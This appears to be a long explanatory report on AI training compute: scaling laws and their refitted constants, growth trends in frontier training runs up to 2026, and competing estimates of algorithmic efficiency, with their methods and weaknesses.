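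Breakdowns also reduce the amount of useful training a system gets from its chips. All the chips in a large run work in step, so one faulty GPU can force the whole job to restart from its last saved state. In one 54-day period Meta recorded 466 interruptions, about one every three hours, most of them unexpected. It still kept the chips training usefully more than 90% of the time by saving often and restarting automatically. Smaller organisations may do worse. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, reports that the main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. It estimates that a realistic repeat would need about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the developers' work to make the supercomputer suitable for a job that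 cannot tolerate faults.

Doubling the number of chips therefore less than doubles the useful training compute. The losses at Meta were modest, though. The larger uncertainty is how much each additional FLOP of useful training achieves.

### A formula for the loss

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained many small language models and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this scaling law:

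L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, like the 0.56 in the toy example with "mat" and "hat". A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

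The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's figures, then fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the original error to two causes. The fitting program used by Hoffmann and colleagues had stopped before finding the best constants, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The published constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their largest model. The new fit gives about 20, which agrees with the two other methods in the 2022 paper.

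### Splitting a fixed budget

With a training budget of C FLOP, C = 6ND, so a developer who wants a larger model must train it on less text. The best split follows from considering a small change. Raising N by 1% lowers the parameter term by α% of its value. It also forces D down by about 1%, which raises the data term by β% of its value. As long as the gain exceeds the loss, the model should be larger. At the best split the two are equal:

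αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the optimal number of parameters (N) grows as C^0.51 and the optimal number of training tokens (D) as C^0.49, where C is training compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about 3.3 times as large on about 3.1 times as much text.

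Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a different balance between model size and training text, with N growing as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues took this to mean a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text for every tenfold increase in compute. They attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which developers normally lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for every run, however short, which made training on less text look less effective than it is. They had also worked mostly with much smaller models, many of them under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an earlier model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice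 exam, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. Meta's engineers ran their own experiments on different text and arrived at about 41 for Llama 3 405B. A moderate error in the ratio makes little difference. At 10^25 FLOP, training a model half the best size on twice as much text raises the predicted loss by only 0.003, and the best split between parameters and tokens could match that result with about 15% less compute.

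The formula may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a version in which the effects of parameters and data interact. When the fit used only a narrow selection from one collection of runs, the new version cut the error score on the most distant predictions from 9.8 to 1.6. With the full collection, the score improved only from 2.5 to 2.3. The program that fits the constants can also settle on a poor answer. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the usual procedure is to run the fit from every point on a grid of starting values and keep the best result. For this formula, the grid has 4,500 combinations of constants.

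### Ten times the compute

With the refitted constants and the best split, the formula gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 0.143 |
| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.095 |
| 10^26 | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 1.880 | 0.063 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.048 and the second by 0.032. Each removes about a third of the loss remaining above E, so halving that remainder takes about 49 times as much compute. These figures are extrapolations, because the largest models in the data had about 16 billion parameters and learned from at most 500 billion tokens. E has a standard error of 0.03, so the remaining room for improvement is also uncertain. The loss depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so these figures are not directly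 comparable with the loss of a model trained on other data.

The fall in loss from 1.960 to 1.912 averages 0.048 nats per token, which adds up to 48 nats, or 69 bits, over a passage of 1,000 tokens. The larger model therefore gives the actual passage nearly 10^21 times the probability that the smaller model does. The improvement may also be uneven, since both models predict most tokens well, such as the second half of a common word. If the whole improvement came from the one token in fifty that depends on following an argument, the loss on those tokens would fall by 2.4 nats, enough to raise the probability of the right token from 8% to 88%.

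Long tasks magnify differences in accuracy per step. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 54%.

Meta used the link between loss and ability to forecast Llama 3 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It first measured how the loss on the correct answers fell with compute in models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly, using the older Llama 2 models as well. On such a curve, the same fall in loss raises the score a little when the score is low, a lot in the middle and a little again near the top. The forecast extrapolated across a nearly 4,000-fold increase in compute and only slightly underestimated the final score. This is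 good evidence that compute predicts ability within one family of models on one test, but it doesn't establish that the same curve holds for other abilities or for models trained differently.

### Training past the optimum

The best split between parameters and training tokens minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run the model afterwards, and a smaller model costs less per token it produces. Many developers therefore train small models on far more text than the formula recommends. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3-1.7B with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, about 21,000 per parameter. Its training took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3's, although it has about a hundredth as many parameters.

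Besiroglu and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 2.14 for Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter. A model with 9.4 billion parameters could reach the same loss after only 190 billion tokens, using about a thirtieth of the training compute. These numbers are rough, because the formula was fitted to models with far fewer tokens per parameter and trained on different text. But they illustrate how poorly training compute alone can predict performance. Most of the extra training compute went into getting the same loss from a smaller model, which needs about a fifth of the compute to run. A ranking by training compute would put Qwen3-1.7B above many models with a lower loss.

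### The trend up to 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Among the five models with the most training compute, the increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. Developers achieved this by using more chips, using better chips and training for longer.

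Estimates of how fast training compute grows depend on the period and the models included. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites OpenAI's 2018 finding that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Including more models and data up to 2021 lengthened the doubling time to 6.2 months, or slightly under fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's summary of its research gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year for the current rate.

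The largest known run in that summary, from July 2026, was Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's training compute, or growth of about 4.2-fold a year. If the leading developers' training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, one of them would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this happened. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were at the top of Epoch's capability index in November 2026. There seem to be no public training-compute figures for these two or the other leading closed models of 2026.

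Enough chips exist for larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could supply about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, eight times Grok 4's total. Longer runs, however, will add less to the growth in training compute than they have so far. Epoch also found that the length of frontier runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, the growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

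### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to train each numbered GPT model with about a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

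Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI moved its effort to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made additional post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches one with $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests. Epoch also thinks OpenAI was short of time, and that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too many experiments.

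GPT-4.5, which had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well on tests as that increase predicted. The prediction comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, in which the blogger tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how test scores depend on pre-training compute. But competitors had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

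More training compute still helps when the method stays the same, but it is a poor guide to which model is better when methods differ. According to Epoch, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, and some larger models did not clearly outperform them. Epoch expected training compute to start rising again once post-training made up most of the budget, because tripling post-training would then nearly triple the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody can check this without published figures.

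### The final run and the rest of the research

All these figures are for final training runs. Before a final run, a laboratory also uses compute to test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models it never releases. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's total was about $5 billion, compared with $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax, so a low share isn't limited to the largest laboratories.

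The shares are in dollars and would be higher in FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. Each share also depends on estimates of what the final runs cost. Open projects can report GPU-hours directly. For the Swiss project's next release, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists about 2 million GPU-hours of logged production training, out of 9 million allocated to the project. The log omits post-training, evaluation, experiments and some phases of production training, which presumably account for much of the other 7 million. The final training of a model family also includes more than its largest run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts all the final runs for the Olmo 3 models at 1.49 million GPU-hours, of which pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.05 million.

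Because final runs use such a small share of a laboratory's compute, it can make one much larger without acquiring more chips if it is willing to give up experiments. A laboratory's total compute can also grow rapidly while its final runs do not. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Yet GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. About half of OpenAI's capacity went to serving users in 2025. According to another Epoch AI analysis, the leading laboratories' compute has so far grown faster than the world's total supply, but once they hold most of that supply, they can expand only as fast as the industry does.

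Experiments also complicate comparisons between laboratories. A laboratory that learns from a competitor's publications which methods work can skip many of the trials, so a final training run of the same size may represent much less total effort. Distillation, such as using a large model to write training text for a smaller one, raises a similar problem. Epoch's analysts ask whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's. The usual convention leaves it out, so much of the smaller model's ability can come from FLOP that its count excludes.

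## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks although its final training run probably used less compute, so OpenAI was getting better performance from each FLOP. The compute saved is a measure of how much OpenAI's methods and data had improved.

### Turning a better method into compute

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10^24 FLOP, and a new method then reaches any given loss with a third of the compute. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. If the developer uses it in a run ten times larger, the new model has 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The old method would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times that of the first model. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, the larger run alone lowers the loss from 1.960 to 1.912, and the new method lowers it to 1.895.

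*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculates how much effective compute grew for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. It multiplies a 300,000-fold increase in training compute by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute.

The compute-equivalent gain measures algorithmic efficiency if the training data stays the same, and software progress if better data also contributes. Many papers call both "algorithmic progress", which hides the contribution of data.

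Using a single multiplier to describe an algorithmic improvement assumes that the new method saves the same factor of compute at every size of training run. On a plot of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the new method's curve would then be the old one moved sideways. If the new curve is steeper, the saving grows with scale, and might be threefold at 10^22 FLOP and thirtyfold at 10^26. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments with small models that the most important gains do grow with scale, but nearly all the yearly estimates below assume a constant factor.

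Distillation also fits the definition poorly, as Anson Ho points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI. If the largest existing model used 10^25 FLOP, distilling it may produce an equally capable model with much less compute. But using the full 10^25 FLOP for distillation won't produce a model more capable than the original.

Researchers can estimate the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score, or by fitting a formula to the results of many released models. Both approaches credit better methods with any improvement that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Errors in the compute figures therefore carry over into the estimate.

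The alternative is a controlled ablation, in which researchers train a model with and without one change and keep everything else the same. This gives much better evidence of what caused a gain. But each comparison needs new training runs, so researchers usually work with small models. They can also test only the changes they know about.

### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Hernandez and Brown trained each later design until it reached that accuracy, then counted the FLOP used.

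EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. The earlier GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass, so it used only 4.3 times less compute overall.

The 44-fold saving means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain.

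The 44-fold estimate is sensitive to training details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown also changed the newer designs' learning-rate schedule so that it fell smoothly instead of in steps. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold but made little difference to final accuracy.

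The choice of target score also affects how much progress is credited to better methods. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look less important, because early designs can soon reach it with more compute. A hard target may be nearly out of reach for early designs however much compute they get, so better methods seem to explain almost all the progress.

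### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models on three standard text collections. They modified the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues so that each passing year has the same effect as adding parameters and training text:

L = (A/N^α) e^(−a*t*) + (B/D^β) e^(−b*t*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b measure how fast each term shrinks when parameters and text stay the same. The effective amount of text doubles every (β/b) ln 2 years, and the effective number of parameters every (α/a) ln 2 years. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times text, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. For instance, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective text every 12 months, effective compute would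 double every 8 months.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred statistical model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. An earlier study of image classification using a similar method found a halving time of 9 months. Ho and colleagues also concluded that growth in compute contributed more than better methods to the improvement in performance over the period.

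They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. The chosen version did well, but several others did nearly as well, including some in which the exponents differed between designs or changed over time. The curves in those versions are not parallel, so the data could not show whether the central assumption holds. Ho's 2026 essay gives the same central estimate, but with a much wider 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year, calculated from updated data.

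### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss on old text collections is a poor guide to whether a recent model can write working software or solve a hard mathematical problem. Benchmarks test these abilities directly, but most become too easy within a few years. The models of 2025 may all get nearly full marks on a test that distinguished between the models of 2021, while the older models would score almost zero on a new test.

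To get a longer record, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model with capability C, taking a benchmark with difficulty D, scores

1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula matches the observed scores as closely as possible. Models that took different tests become comparable because other models took both.

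To set the scale's zero and unit, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which correspond to WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical harder test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4, the two models would score 0.4% and 20%.

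The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with continually updated results and a more convenient scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. But a single number can hide differences in ability. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164.

### From capability to a yearly gain

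*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the effect of compute from everything else by assuming that C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. k measures how much capability increases with additional compute, and b measures the quality of methods and data. Within a family of models made by the same recipe, b should be constant, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k. Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were the three families with enough data to estimate it.

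The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 to capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This figure depends heavily on k. Estimating k from only the Llama 2 models gives 4-fold a year, and estimating it from only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20-fold. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried the fixed-score method, finding later models that matched an earlier one's capability with less compute. The median was about 10-fold a year, but results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and release date together gave 20-fold, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40.

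A few awkward comparisons between models can produce absurd estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that saving were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

### Catching up with earlier models

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly other developers could match a capability after someone first reached it.

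The analysis measured capability as an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each threshold score (5, 10, 15 and so on), it picked out every model that reached the threshold with less training compute than any before it, then fitted a line through those models. The median slope was a 16-fold saving in training compute per year. An average weighted towards the more reliable thresholds was 57-fold, the source of the "60×" in the title. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold saving in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

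One comparison between two models supports a high estimate of algorithmic progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That pace would amount to a 40-fold saving in training compute a year. But the newer model reasoned at length before answering, which used many more tokens, so the extra compute needed to run it offset some of the saving in training.

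The lines fitted to individual thresholds are less reassuring, because their slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A reader of the forum version of the MIRI analysis argued that the high average came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that used a lot of compute for their ability. Removing both lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew that claim.

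The two sides also made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 66 on the index. MIRI's author predicted that a year later somebody could reach 65 with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. Checking the predictions requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, because its component tests change over time.

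Catching up is easier than improving the best models. Followers can distil a leading model or use it to generate training text, and they know that the result is possible. Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing what older methods could have achieved with far more compute, and usually nobody has tried. Multiplying MIRI's rate by the growth in the largest training runs would therefore overstate the growth in effective compute at the frontier.

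### How fast is it now?

Ho's own best guess in the 2026 essay for Epoch AI is an efficiency gain of about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He says the guess might change from day to day. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that used the same training compute but did far better on the MMLU exam. He uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in older GPT models to convert that improvement into a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

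| Estimate | Models and measure | Method | Compute saved per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019; AlexNet's accuracy | Least compute at a fixed score | 1.7-fold | No interval; 30-fold instead of 44-fold in total if AlexNet's training had stopped earlier |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023; loss | Formula fitted to many models | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
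| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, mainly since 2023; combined benchmarks | Formula fitted to many models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across three families |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025; average of ten benchmarks | Least compute at a fixed score | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | Evidence from several studies | Judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

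The rising estimates may not mean that progress has sped up. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training and measures loss, which better training data improves only slightly if the test text stays the same. The later estimates use benchmarks, so they also reflect better data and some of the gains from post-training, including those in the new reasoning models.

Published summaries differ accordingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. At 3-fold a year, a developer could reproduce a given capability with a tenth of the compute after 25 months. At 10-fold this would take 12 months, and at 60-fold about 7. Rules that apply only to training runs above a fixed number of FLOP would therefore become outdated much sooner at the higher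 rates.

### When laboratories differ in more than compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses a formula that treats all laboratories' methods as equally good in a given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could seriously distort the result, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

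Suppose the laboratories with the most training data also have the best methods. Their models will have a low loss for both reasons, but the formula includes only the data, so it overestimates how much additional data reduces the loss. Since datasets grew over the years, it also overestimates how much of the historical improvement came from data and underestimates the yearly gain from better methods.

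The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with better methods might beat its competitors with a modest amount of data and see no reason to use more. The formula would then underestimate the value of data and overestimate progress in methods. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much methods vary.

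There is good evidence that methods vary a lot. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' own techniques make up to a 61-fold difference in the compute needed for a given capability, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period studied. But this doesn't establish the direction of the bias.

Whitfill roughly gauges the size of the possible error by comparing estimates of β, the exponent for training text. Controlled experiments gave about 0.37, and the 2024 study gave about 0.04. Because the yearly gain is inversely proportional to β, he suggests that the study may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of nine. If that applied to the whole estimate, the gain would be about 12% a year instead of 2.7-fold. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating.

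The comparison of exponents is weak evidence, though. Whitfill himself notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. One is that the controlled experiments fitted only the loss above E, where E is the loss that no model can remove, whereas the 2024 study mostly left E out. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP removes a third of the loss above E but only about 2.5% of the total loss. A formula without E therefore needs smaller exponents to fit the much flatter curve of total loss. The 2024 study found that including E made little difference to the halving time, so a small β does not necessarily mean that the rate is exaggerated.

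*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids the problem by estimating the value of compute within families that share a recipe. When the researchers instead estimated k from all the models together, it rose from 0.168 to 0.22, and the yearly gain fell from 6-fold to 2.7-fold. Three families from one company are thin evidence for the 6-fold figure. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or data from cases where something unrelated to the quality of methods changed how much compute laboratories used.

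### Training for the test

If developers train models to do well on particular benchmarks, scores can improve faster than general ability, and estimates based on those scores exaggerate progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this using benchmarks published since 2024. They estimated each model's capability first from nine benchmarks for which the leading laboratories had reported results, then from ten for which the laboratories had not.

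On average, capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference this large, so the result is not statistically significant. It suggests that targeting did not create most of the measured gain, but it can't rule out targeting that helps on both sets, such as training on many exam-style questions. Ho thinks the problem justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress.

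A benchmark can also favour newer models even when their developers don't target it. The Artificial Analysis index includes tasks that require software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023. Later models therefore seem to need far less compute for the same score, but some of the difference arises because developers began training models to use tools.

### Counting the same gain twice

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, guessed in 2025 that better methods were increasing effective compute about 4-fold a year. He cited an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling. He said that progress had probably sped up since then and that the older estimate had left out efficiency and hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steve Byrnes suspects that some of the gains in Amodei's figure also count as growth in compute.

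For example, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips at 60% utilisation and buys another 1,000. The larger network causes delays that cut utilisation to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might reasonably record a 1.5-fold improvement. But the laboratory now does exactly twice as much useful arithmetic as before, so multiplying the doubling of compute by 1.5 would wrongly give a threefold increase. The same mistake can occur when new chips support faster but less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training to use it, because the chips' higher peak speed already includes that gain.

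Such improvements also have a limit, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. A reader of the essay listed utilisation in several large training runs: 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022, and between 38% and 55% in 2024 and 2025. Engineers worked hard over those years, but mostly to stop larger clusters from becoming less efficient.

Other readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate and had not claimed 4-fold a year throughout the history of language models. Byrnes replied that Amodei's description of frequent small gains and occasional tenfold ones still implied an implausibly large total. He also acknowledged that he has no experience of training language models, so his account of Amodei's reasoning is a guess. The objection about utilisation barely applies to the studies in the table, because they measure FLOP rather than money or chips,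 and estimates of FLOP from parameters and tokens do not change with utilisation.

Double counting also affects how much confidence we should take from estimates that agree. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four measures of efficiency and treats the agreement between training and running costs as a reason to include both. Byrnes had noticed a similar agreement among halving times of 8 months for pre-training compute, 6 months from Amodei and 7.5 months for the cost of running models. He thinks it is a coincidence, and that the last figure mostly reflects developers having better large models to distil into small ones.

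### From GPT-2 to nanochat

Byrnes checks his account against GPT-2, for which the cost of the original training and the cost of matching it later are both known. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, or about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's open project nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year.

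Byrnes suggests that the saving "might be something like" this:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's general trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year, over seven years |
| Better learning methods | 5 | Guess, informed by published experiments |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better training data | 8 | Guess |
| Product | 600 | Measured total of about 590 |

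The factors multiply to the right total, but so would many other combinations, and only the total comes from the actual runs. The eightfold figure for data is plausible, since GPT-2's training data was web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's was text selected for educational value. But nobody has trained nanochat on GPT-2's data to measure the difference.

Even the hardware factor looks doubtful for this pair of runs. Karpathy's figures imply that an H100 cost about $3 per hour and a TPU v3 cost $8, and the H100's peak speed is roughly eight times as high. A dollar therefore bought about 21 times as much peak computing capacity, not 6 times. That leaves a factor of about 28 for learning methods, data and code together, instead of Byrnes's 100. Over seven years, a 28-fold gain works out to 1.6-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain to 1.9-fold a year. Both rates are below even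 the 2024 estimate, but they come from a very small model, and the saving could be larger at frontier scale if the gains from better methods grow with compute.

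## Why an algorithm's gain depends on the amount of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests the usual assumption that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to work out which inventions caused this. In small models, the inventions they tested produced less than a 10-fold gain. They concluded that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefit grows with training compute. In total, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in the first version of the paper (November 2025) and a 3,360-fold gain in the revision (November 2026).

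### Swapping out one part at a time

The study compares long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) with Transformers. An LSTM, the usual choice for language before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, lets every token draw information directly from the tokens before it.

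Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then retrained it with one component at a time replaced by an older equivalent. They compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model, to an earlier point in each layer. AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, was 1.67 times as efficient as plain gradient descent. A newer way of marking each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 5%.

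Multiplying these gains together overstates their combined effect. When the team reverted four components together, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team attributes this to parts being suited to each other. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributes.

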